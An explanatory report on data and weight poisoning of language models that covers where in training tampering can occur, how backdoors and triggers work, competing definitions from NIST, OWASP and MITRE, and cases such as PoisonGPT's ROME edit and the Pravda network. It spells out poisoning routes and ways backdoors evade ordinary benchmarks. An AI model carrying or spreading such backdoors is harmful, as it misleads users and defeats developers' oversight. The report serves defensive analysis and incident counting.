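# Poisoning of large language models: what counts as an incident, how it is detected, and whether it is rising

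## How language models are trained and where they can be tampered with

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Poisoning a model means deliberately tampering with its training data, or with the finished model, so that it behaves as the attacker wants, though the exact limits of this definition are disputed. Different people can tamper with a model at different stages of its development, and the traces they leave also vary by stage.

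A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Most current models have billions of them. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. The weights contain no hand-written rules, and no one can yet read them the way a programmer reads source code.

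Suppose somebody has tampered with a model that answers cookery questions. It gives thousands of users sensible answers, but when one of them happens to type the nonsense word "blorvick" in a question, it replies with a string of random letters. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the word that sets it off is called the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built real models much like the invented egg model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and as few as 250 doctored documents made a model write gibberish after a trigger while it still wrote ordinary text without it. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, contributed researchers to the work and said in its own account that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful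 behaviours.

### Pretraining

Pretraining, the first stage, uses nearly all of a model's training text. Commercial developers keep most details private, so the best worked example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, program code and encyclopedia articles, followed by a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of higher quality. The paper classes more than half of those 100 billion tokens as synthetic, which mostly means that other AI models wrote or rewrote them.

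The public description of a commercial model's training data looks similar in outline but lacks detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own web crawler, unnamed third parties with private datasets, users of OpenAI's products, and other AI models. Common Crawl is the only dataset the seven-page document names.

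Outsiders can tamper with training data through the public web. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that training sets take their Wikipedia text from periodic snapshots of the site. A false edit that is live when the snapshot captures the page stays in the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the article an hour later. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the content themselves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

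Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern training set, though, and most web pages belong to somebody. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how far an outsider could get with nothing more than public comment sections. Three parties stand in the way: the site owner decides whether strangers can post, the operator of the crawler decides what to collect, and the developer decides what to keep. Graf and colleagues put a number on each step:

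- They found comment systems on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages.
- About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text.
- Of those, 5.5% got through filters that the researchers took from Olmo 3's pipeline.

Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13% of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the Olmo 3 data (0.067%). The estimate is probably too high, because it comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced existing comments on saved pages with their own text, so moderators had no chance to delete it. The same method showed that text in automated advertisements hardly matters, because the main content of the advertisement never reaches the plain text that crawlers extract.

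A contractor who sells or licenses a dataset can tamper with training data more directly than someone who relies on a web crawl to collect their material. An employee with permission to change the stored data or the filters can do so even more directly. Published research covers insiders much less than outsiders, and NIST says its map of a model's life cycle leaves out insider threats, among other things.

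Developers have the training text and can keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so in principle they can check everything afterwards, but the text is far too long to read. At five tokens a second, day and night, one person would need about 37,000 years to read Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, which can work in an attacker's favour. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the web documents that scored highest for quality up to seven times in the training mix, so a poisoned document that scored well enough would presumably be repeated too.

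Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may mean retraining it from scratch, so discovering the problem late can be expensive. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

A freshly pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of questions with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset and higher in quality, so each example has more influence on the model.

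The suppliers change as well. OpenAI's summary mentions vendors and "experienced professionals" who create data representing real office work, along with examples that AI models generate. Users can also supply data. OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's Transparency Hub page for Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. OpenAI's summary does not give the stage at which it uses conversations, so it is hard to tell how much influence this gives an ordinary account holder.

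Most researchers regard fine-tuning data as harder to reach than web text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) states that access to fine-tuning data permits more potent attacks, but that developers often check and curate this data by hand. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, call such data "usually privately curated and safe", which is a premise of their experiment that they did not test. Souly and colleagues are more guarded, noting that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less well. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how good the checking is.

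A developer that checks its data well can find and remove poisoned examples much more easily in a fine-tuning set than in web text. The set is small enough for the developer to inspect a substantial sample, and if it records who wrote each example, it can remove everything from one contractor and retrain within days.

Clean fine-tuning does not reliably remove poisoning introduced earlier. Hu and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining and kept every later training stage clean, yet some of the backdoors survived. Graf and colleagues produced a subtler effect, a bias towards one company over a competitor. It faded much more than the backdoors did, and faded most in the larger models they tested.

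### Training on ratings

Next the developer trains the model on judgements about its answers. In the classic version, people compare answers to the same question and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the main model's weights so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Newer methods differ from this; Olmo 3's developers, for example, trained it directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the answer is right.

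Human raters are often contractors hired through another company. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it works with platforms that engage crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A dishonest rater can mark bad answers as good. One rater among many probably has little effect by voting at random, but could have more by consistently misrating answers that involve a particular word or subject. NIST includes human feedback among the places where an attacker could plant a backdoor. An insider could instead change the reward model or the checking program.

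Developers often train a smaller model, the student, under the guidance of a stronger one, the teacher. They may have downloaded the teacher, in which case another outside party can influence the student almost unnoticed. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines the case in which an attacker publishes a backdoored teacher on a third-party platform. In this scenario, the attacker does not control the student's training settings or directly supply malicious labels, and the developer's own training run passes the backdoor to the student.

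Afterwards, the developer can review the ratings, compare raters who judged the same answers, and test the reward model separately. The developer can also compare checkpoints from before and after. Anthropic takes snapshots throughout training and runs some of its safety tests on several of them. However, the published tests of this kind measure dangerous abilities, and they would not reveal a backdoor triggered by an unknown word unless a tester happened to use that word.

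### Release

Who can tamper with a model after its release depends on whether the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them on its own servers and lets customers use the model through an interface.

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain or edit them and upload the result as an improved or more convenient version. NIST calls this model poisoning, and cites research in which backdoors persisted after later users fine-tuned the model or gave it extra safety training. If the original developer learns of the altered file, it can compare the file with its own and see that the weights differ, but the difference alone does not reveal what the change does.

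When a company keeps a model's weights private and offers access only through an interface, redistributors can't tamper with the weights unless they steal them. Customers sometimes still can, because some companies let them upload examples and fine-tune a version of the model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) covers attacks that weaken a model's safety training using only such a service, and Souly and colleagues ran some of their backdoor experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo this way. Fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy, so the danger is to people who use the product the customer builds on it.

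### What the attacker wants

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. In older machine-learning systems, an attacker could do this by swapping the labels on training examples, so that spam was marked as genuine mail and genuine mail as spam. This lowers ordinary test scores, so a developer who monitors them has a fair chance of noticing the damage.

An attacker may instead want to change a model's answers on one subject. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one of two competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, and measured which company the model preferred in otherwise identical sentences. This kind of attack needs no secret word, so anybody who asks about the subject may get the slanted answer. But each answer looks like an opinion or a simple mistake, and general tests rarely cover the subject. Developers commonly clean web text by having another model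 rewrite it before training. This rewriting preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of false claims planted in plausible prose, but removed the signal of gibberish-type poison.

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be a made-up word like "Blorvick", which no one types by accident, but it can also be text that turns up in normal work, as Hu and colleagues showed with names in file paths. Ordinary tests are almost useless for detecting backdoors. In the same study, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model of the same size.

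The literature does not classify these aims consistently. Graf and colleagues count making a model produce nonsense after certain phrases as degrading the model, although it is also a backdoor. NIST's example of poisoning aimed at particular queries uses queries that contain a trigger word, which also fits the description of a backdoor. Counts based on these categories therefore overlap too.

### Why a downloader has less to inspect

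*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups the known defences by when they apply. Removing suspicious examples requires access to the training set. Limiting the effect of bad examples during training requires control of the training run. Testing a finished model for signs of poisoning requires its weights and, usually, a small amount of data known to be clean. Someone who has downloaded a model but has no access to its training data or training run can attempt only this last defence.

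| Who is inspecting | Training data | Earlier checkpoints | Final weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes, if saved | Yes | Yes |
| Downloader of a fully open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloader of weights alone | No | Sometimes the pretrained version | Yes | Yes |
| Customer using an interface | No | No | No | Yes |

Fully open models such as Olmo and Apertus are the exception, because their training data are known and their developers released checkpoints after pretraining and each later stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what changes inside models after pretraining, used them for this reason. For Google's Gemma 3, it compared only the pretrained and final versions. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no published pretrained version to compare with the final one.

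The egg model's developer can search the training text for documents that turn into gibberish, find the unusual word they share, and check which checkpoint first reacted to it. Someone who downloads the model has only its several billion weights, and the model gives good advice about eggs in ordinary use. To discover the poisoning, they would have to guess the word or find some sign of it in the weights.

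Developers sometimes use other developers' models to produce training data. OpenAI generates part of its synthetic data with third-party models, and the Olmo team used Qwen3 to rewrite web pages about mathematics. Developers can read the text these models produce, but publishing Olmo's data does not reveal what Qwen3 was trained on.

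## What counts as a poisoning incident

Suppose a cookery chatbot tells someone to boil an egg for forty minutes. An attacker may have planted that figure in the training documents or edited the model's weights. The chatbot may also have read it on a web page while answering, or learned it from a typo in a recipe. Anyone counting poisoning incidents has to decide which of these causes to include, and the official definitions differ.

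### Where the official definitions disagree

NIST intends its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as a common vocabulary for other standards. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks security risks in software, covered poisoning in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry it replaced in August 2026. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, publicly warned about data poisoning in August 2025.

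All of them cover planting false or altered documents in a training set. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* also covers changing only the documents' labels. MITRE's *Data* adds that attackers can change labels through a hired labelling service.

Retrieval is where the definitions differ most. Many chatbots search the web, or a company's own files, before they answer. The software fetches passages that look relevant and pastes them into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. The weights stay exactly as they were. So somebody who plants a false passage where the software will find it can change the answer without touching the model. Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks through such material as indirect prompt injection, which has its own chapter, separate from data poisoning. ATLAS also keeps retrieval apart, under a technique called RAG Poisoning, according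 to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a company that sells attack detection. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for looking things up before answering.)

OWASP's position has changed. Its 2025 entry counts tampering with "embedding data" as poisoning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and retrieval software compares embeddings to match a question with passages. "Embedding data" could mean the text used to train the program that produces embeddings, which is training data, or the stored documents themselves, which are not. The entry doesn't specify which. The list that OWASP (2026) published in August seems to include retrieval. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by a security training company, names retrieval among the stages where poisoning can happen. But the new list also has a separate entry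 for weaknesses in embeddings, which covers retrieval too, so two careful people could classify the same planted document under different entries.

The entries on altered weights also overlap. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers direct edits to the weights, further fine-tuning, and training on poisoned data. Training on poisoned data is also the subject of *Poison Training Data*, so one attack can match two ATLAS entries, and anyone who adds up matches will count it twice. OWASP's 2025 entry mentions model poisoning in its title but defines only data poisoning. The NIST index for generative AI lists model poisoning only as a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on something the victim gets from someone else.

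"Model poisoning" also has a different meaning in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own machines and send back proposed changes. There it means sending malicious changes, so "weight tampering" is a clearer name for editing or retraining a finished model to make it misbehave.

Sources also differ on whether ordinary malware distributed with a model counts as poisoning. A model on a download site is a package of files, and some file formats can run code when a user opens them. OWASP describes this kind of malware as a risk "beyond data poisoning". ATLAS uses the term more loosely. Its technique Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, added in July 2026, covers datasets, models and tools for AI agents, and Vectra AI applies it to a model package whose only known fault was that it stole passwords.

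NIST and MITRE both require poisoning to involve an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without one, such as plain inaccuracy. OWASP is less strict. Its 2025 examples include users who unknowingly feed confidential information into a model and developers who train on unchecked data. The 2026 entry, as Vectra AI quotes it, goes further and describes manipulation by "an adversary (or unsafe process)".

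The Chinese ministry's warning is similarly broad. The ministry counts false information, fiction and biased opinion as contamination of training data, and it worries that false text from one model will end up in the training data of the next, which requires no attacker. It also says that harmful output rises by 11.2% when 0.01% of a training set is false text. That number matches a result published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Vectra AI, that experiment measured harmful completions from models with 1.3 billion weights after medical misinformation was planted. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of false text in general.

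### A three-part test

A narrower rule works better for counting. An event is a poisoning incident if someone's deliberate act changed training data or weights, and that person intended or achieved a lasting effect on the model's behaviour. An act aimed at training data still counts as an attempt if a filter discards the material. People have reasonable objections to every part of this rule.

#### A deliberate act

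Developers can't tell from a dataset alone whether someone meant to poison it. If a developer finds 300 pages that recommend cooking an egg for forty minutes, the pages may be part of a campaign, or 299 websites may have copied one mistake. If the model gives bad advice as a result, the developer has to fix it in either case, which is presumably why OWASP included "unsafe process" in its definition.

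That is a good reason for a security team to handle both problems together, but a count of poisoning incidents should include only deliberate ones. Every large training set contains errors, so without the requirement of intent, every language model would count as an incident and the total would only measure how many models exist.

Many cases show signs of intent. A nonsense word that always precedes gibberish is hard to explain innocently. So is text that a web page hides from human readers, or an account whose name differs by one letter from a well-known developer's. These signs are not proof, and a case with none of them is best recorded as "cause unknown".

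To count as poisoning, an act must be intended to change what a model does. Propaganda written for human readers may end up in a training set by accident, and this is not poisoning, even if the falsehoods are deliberate. The reason for wanting to change the model is irrelevant, so a protester, a criminal and an advertiser can all poison one.

Whether the poisoner had permission also matters. Souly and colleagues poisoned dozens of models in experiments, but these weren't incidents because the models were their own and nobody else relied on them. A company that trains its own chatbot to praise its products is deciding how the chatbot should behave, which isn't tampering even if customers dislike it. An employee who does the same thing without the company's knowledge is tampering, though outsiders will often be unable to tell the two cases apart.

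#### A change to training data or weights

Many people would reject this requirement because it excludes retrieval poisoning. Users who get a false answer don't care where it was stored. Planting a web page is also far easier than getting a document through a developer's filters and into a training run, so the requirement may exclude the manipulation that ordinary users are most likely to meet.

Retrieval poisoning seems worth counting carefully, but that doesn't mean it belongs in the same total as training-data poisoning. If a website's owner removes a false page, a chatbot that retrieved it should recover once its search index updates, whereas a developer who trained a model on the page may have to retrain the model. Retrieval also often leaves a link or a log entry as evidence, while a model's weights contain no record of which document it learned something from.

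Counting poisoned training data and planted web pages together can also distort trends. Companies have added web search to chatbots that used to answer from their weights alone, which gives planted pages more chances to influence an answer. The combined total could therefore rise steeply in a year when training data poisoning did not increase.

An investigator can sometimes tell which of the two has happened. The simplest check is to turn off web search and repeat the question. If the false claim disappears, the model probably looked it up. Dates also help, because a model cannot have learned during training from a page written after the training data was collected. If the claim persists without search, that does not prove the training data was poisoned, because the model may have learned it from an innocent source. Only the developer can search the training documents to find out.

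One page can poison both retrieval and training data. A search tool may fetch it today, and a crawler may collect it to train next year's model. The page is then a case of retrieval poisoning and, if its author intended it to be used in training, also an attempt at data poisoning, but each classification needs separate evidence.

Other attacks change what a model reads without changing what it has learned. ATLAS has an entry called AI Agent Context Poisoning, which includes planting text in the notes that an AI agent keeps between sessions. Such text can influence the agent for months, but deleting the notes removes it. Changing the instructions that a company gives its chatbot before every conversation doesn't alter what the model has learned either. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an unauthorised change to such instructions when its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white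 genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The change was deliberate and evidently meant to have an effect, but it doesn't count as poisoning because xAI could reverse it by restoring the earlier text.

#### A lasting effect, intended or achieved

Counting every intentional attempt as an incident would include many hopeless ones, such as a single blog post that asks future chatbots to love its author. But requiring a proven effect would exclude nearly every case, because developers rarely publish what they find in their data and outsiders can seldom run the comparison with a clean model needed to prove an effect.

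Both complaints are correct, and recording attempts and successes separately addresses them. Recording an attempt requires evidence of what somebody was trying to do, while recording a success requires measurements of the model, which is a much harder standard to meet.

"Lasting" means that the behaviour remains when the attacker's text is no longer in the model's input. Somebody who types an instruction into a chat window can make a chatbot misbehave, but the effect does not carry over to the next user's conversation. A lasting effect need not be permanent, so a backdoor that fades after further training still counts.

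The effect also has to be on the model, so password theft doesn't count, however long the consequences last for the victim. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Erode Dataset Integrity* is harder to classify. It describes people who corrupt part of a dataset to make it less useful, to reduce trust in it, or to make its users waste effort on corrections. Corrupting training data only to waste a developer's time is a different kind of sabotage, because it isn't meant to change a model. But the aims are hard to separate in practice, since someone who wants to make a dataset useless presumably hopes that models trained on it will be worse.

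### False claims that chatbots repeat

In March 2026 Chinese state television got chatbots to recommend a smartwatch it had made up. Marketing firms sell a legal version of this, called generative engine optimisation, in which they arrange web content so that chatbots mention a client's product.

The demonstration showed that chatbots would recommend a fictional watch, whose supposed merits can only have come from text that somebody had written for the purpose. The recommendation alone does not establish that the models had been poisoned. Developers usually finish collecting training data months before they release a model, whereas a chatbot with web search can find a page soon after it goes online. The chatbots are therefore much more likely to have found the text through search. To show data poisoning, somebody would have to get the same recommendation with search turned off, preferably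 from a model whose developer could find the planted text in its training data.

The Pravda network is harder to classify. It is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seem to read the sites, so the project suggested that the articles were really meant for software, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

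NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this idea in a March 2025 audit. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers. In 56 answers, they linked to a page on the network.

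Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the interpretation later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots with their own questions and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. The references tended to appear in answers about narrow subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers called this a data void, where a chatbot searches for a claim, finds only the propaganda, and uses it.

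The 33% and 5% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different kinds of prompts. Two of NewsGuard's three phrasings either presupposed the falsehood or asked for help with it. Such prompts are a fair test of whether a chatbot resists manipulation, but they give a poor estimate of what a typical user sees. The results are much closer for links to the network, which appeared in 12% of answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8% in the later study.

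Neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights. A link in an answer is evidence that the model retrieved the page, and a repeated claim without a link could have come from the network, from other Russian media or from the question itself. Crawlers that gather training data may well have collected some of the articles, and some of those may have got past the filters, but this is an inference.

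Intent is uncertain too. The best-known evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who produces pro-Kremlin material. In January 2025 he told an audience there that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that somebody in those circles had the idea, but not that the operators of the Pravda sites built them for that purpose. The data-void explanation doesn't settle the question either, because a sensible manipulator would target subjects that nobody else covers.

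Chatbot answers that cite the network's pages count as retrieval poisoning if the network's operators planted false text and the chatbots looked it up. No one has proven that the network has poisoned training data.

### Bad packages on a download site

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models and datasets. In May 2026 HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, reported on a model repository that had topped the site's list of trending models. The repository contained a loader, a small program that users run to start a model. The loader fetched and ran an infostealer, malware that searches Windows computers for browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

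HiddenLayer had the loader and the malware, so what those files did is well established, but how many people they affected is less clear. According to figures that Vectra AI quotes from the report, the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The number of victims could be far lower than the number of downloads, because the malware ran only on Windows and only for people who started the loader, and automated systems can download a file many times without anyone opening it.

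None of these findings concern the model's answers. The attackers used a popular kind of file as bait, and they could have used a game or a tax form instead. Vectra AI calls this "artifact poisoning" and describes it as the main incident of 2026, though it acknowledges that the attack worked as ordinary malware. Readers who see only the heading may think someone corrupted a language model.

The phrase "malicious dataset" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either poisoning or an attack on the software that handles the data. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that intruders had used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of its machines. The dataset exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, and the attack took effect before anyone could train a model on the data. Vectra AI correctly classes the incident as code execution rather than poisoning.

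These attacks are possible because some model files use pickle, a common Python format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when a user opens the file, so an attacker can add an instruction that downloads malware. The weights in the same file may be sound, but if they are also poisoned, the file belongs in two categories, and removing the malware would leave the planted behaviour in place.

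Mithril Security, a French company, had shown the reverse situation in July 2023 with a tampered model in a file that contained no malware. The company took GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and changed a single fact, so that the model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. Mithril called the altered model PoisonGPT and put it on Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

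The company used a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). Researchers had found that certain layers in the middle of a language model behave somewhat like a look-up table, in which the internal pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. Without retraining the model, ROME makes a small change to one layer's weights so that the pattern for the chosen subject retrieves a different fact, while patterns for other subjects retrieve nearly the same things as before. On the benchmark Mithril used to compare the two models, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points.

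PoisonGPT passes all three parts of the test. Mithril changed the weights on purpose, and the model gave the false answer to anybody who asked. It is less clear that anyone would have been fooled. Mithril assumed that users would mistake the misspelt name for the real one and build the model into their products, and it disclosed the tampering itself before any such harm came to light. It was also developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The case involved real weight tampering but was a demonstration, so a list of hostile incidents should leave it out or label it as one.

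### Spoiled data, on purpose and by accident

Some artists and website owners corrupt their own material because they object to companies training on it without permission. The best-known tool is Nightshade, from the University of Chicago. It alters a picture's pixels in ways people hardly notice, so that an image generator trained on the picture learns to associate, for example, the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Vectra AI notes that, in experiments, Nightshade's developers needed fewer than 100 altered pictures to control what the generator Stable Diffusion SDXL produced for a particular prompt.

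Nightshade's users are therefore attempting data poisoning, though of image models. The definition describes only what they are trying to do to the model, and leaves open whether they are entitled to do it. Many people will think they are, and may object to calling someone an attacker for altering a picture on their own website when the company that copied it never asked.

These artists' intentions are much clearer than their results. An altered picture has no effect unless a developer collects it, keeps it and trains on it, and in the published experiments the researchers did the training themselves. People also confuse Nightshade with protective tools such as Glaze, which are meant to stop a generator from imitating an artist's style. A 2024 preprint found that common protective tools gave artists a false sense of security because ordinary image-enlarging software weakened the protection.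 Vectra AI is right that this finding has little bearing on Nightshade, which is designed to damage the model rather than shield the picture.

For text, the nearest equivalent is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, lets its users fill the maze with random babble in the hope that a developer will train on it. This also counts as an attempt at data poisoning, though probably a weak one in most cases, because quality filters are best at removing babble. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, launched a similar maze two months later to waste crawlers' time. That maze is not a poisoning attempt, because Cloudflare filled it with accurate scientific facts to avoid spreading false information.

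The effects of an accident can last as long as those of an attack. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in a number of scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, writing in *The Conversation* in 2025, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software apparently read across two columns of print and joined "vegetative" from one to "electron microscopy" from the other. A translation error from Persian seems to have spread it further. When the researchers gave language models passages from the original papers to complete, GPT-3 and several later models produced the phrase, but older models did not. They thought the models had most likely picked it up from Common Crawl.

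In this case, the training data was wrong and the false phrase persisted across several generations of models. The account of how it entered the data is partly a reconstruction, since the companies do not publish their training sets. Nobody introduced the error deliberately, so it is not poisoning under the test, though it could be under the "unsafe process" wording of OWASP's 2026 entry.

Retrieval can also go wrong by accident. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, apparently based on an old Reddit joke. Someone had written the joke to amuse people, years before the summaries existed. If a rival had posted it to embarrass Google, the answer would have been the same, but the case would count as retrieval poisoning.

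| Case | Deliberately aimed at a model's output? | Training data or weights changed? | Lasting effect on a model? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented smartwatch, 2026 | Yes, as a demonstration | Not shown | Not shown | Retrieval poisoning, most likely |
| Pravda network | Plausible | Not shown | Not shown | Retrieval poisoning where chatbots cite its pages; data poisoning unproven |
| Infostealer repository, 2026 | No, aimed at people's computers | Not shown | Not shown | Malicious model file |
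| Malicious dataset at Hugging Face, 2026 | No, aimed at the site's machines | No training involved | No | None |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes, as a demonstration | Yes, weights | Yes | Weight tampering |
| Pictures altered with Nightshade | Yes | Only if a developer trains on them | In experiments | Data poisoning (attempt) |
| Tarpits filled with babble | Yes | Only if a developer trains on it | Not shown | Data poisoning (attempt) |
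| Cloudflare's maze of true facts | No, aimed at crawlers | Possibly | Not intended | None |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | No | Yes, by accident | Yes | None |
| Glue on pizza, 2024 | No | Not shown | Not shown | None |

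## When an attempt becomes a successful poisoning

Somebody who fills a tarpit with babble has attempted data poisoning, but the attempt succeeds only if a developer trains a model on the babble and this changes the model's behaviour. An attempt can fail at several points before that, and later training can undo a change before the model reaches the public. It therefore helps to know both whether an attempt succeeded and how far it got.

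### From planted text to harm

Suppose somebody wants next year's cookery chatbots to write gibberish whenever a question contains "blorvick". They write documents that pair the word with gibberish and post them on public websites. A crawler has to copy those pages before the site owners delete them. The developer's filters have to let the documents through, and the developer has to train on them, which isn't certain because it may collect more text than it uses. The model then has to learn the connection and keep it through fine-tuning and training on ratings. Even then, the poisoning has no effect until a user types the word or the chatbot reads it in a web page or file.

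| Stage | Evidence that would establish it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The document, with an edit history or upload log | The website's owner, and sometimes anyone |
| Collected | A copy in the crawl | The crawler's operator; anyone, for Common Crawl |
| Kept after filtering | A copy in the filtered dataset | The developer; anyone, for fully open models |
| Trained on | A record of the documents that the training run used | The developer; anyone, for some fully open models |
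| Changed the model's behaviour | Tests with and without the trigger, on this model and a clean one | Usually only the developer, which has the checkpoints |
| Survived later training | The same tests on the released model | Anyone who can use the model and knows the trigger |
| Triggered, or caused harm | Conversation logs and victims' reports | The company running the chatbot, and the victims |

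A website owner can show that somebody planted a document, but usually can't find out whether a developer trained on it. The attacker knows the trigger, so they can check whether the poisoning worked by typing it into the finished chatbot.

That check can establish several stages at once. Suppose a chatbot with web search turned off writes gibberish after a made-up word that appears only on planted pages, but not after other made-up words. The developer very likely collected those pages, kept them and trained on them. A negative result is much less informative, because a filter may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned the connection and then lost it.

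An attempt becomes a successful poisoning when tests show that a trained model's behaviour has changed in the intended way. The change may appear in a checkpoint but not in the released model, so a claim of success should specify which version was tested. A successful poisoning may still do no harm, for example if nobody triggers the backdoor, but a backdoor in an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) could do damage the first time it is triggered. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft post about coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on somebody else's machine.

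An attacker who alters a model's weights directly doesn't need crawlers to collect poisoned data or filters to miss it, but does need somebody to download the altered copy. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a hostile fine-tuned version is a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. People who keep using the original release are unaffected.

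### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If a tester asks the egg model 100 questions containing "blorvick" and gets gibberish 84 times, the attack success rate is 84%.

That figure alone doesn't show that there is a backdoor, because a badly damaged model might answer 84% of all questions with gibberish, whatever words they contain. So the tester asks the same 100 questions without the trigger word and gets gibberish three times. The rate is 81 percentage points higher with the word than without it, which is good evidence that the word is responsible.

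The 3% rate of gibberish without the trigger could expose the backdoor. Suppose the chatbot receives a million questions and 100 of them contain "blorvick". It would write gibberish in response to about 84 of those and about 30,000 of the others, so nearly all the gibberish would go to people who hadn't typed the word. Even a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have about a 95% chance of seeing gibberish at least once in 100 ordinary questions. A backdoor is likely to stay hidden only if the model misbehaves without the trigger about as rarely as a clean model does.

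Testers therefore need a clean model for comparison, ideally one trained in the same way but without the poison. Clean models almost never answer cookery questions with gibberish, but they do sometimes write insecure code, so if insecure code is the planted behaviour, a rate of 3% might be normal. Testers should also give the clean model the questions containing the trigger, because a strange word might disrupt any model's output.

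The number of prompts matters too. For 84 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 90%, and for three out of 100 it runs from about 1% to 8.5%. With only ten prompts, a perfect score can overstate a backdoor's reliability, since one that works only three-quarters of the time would achieve it in about one test in 18.

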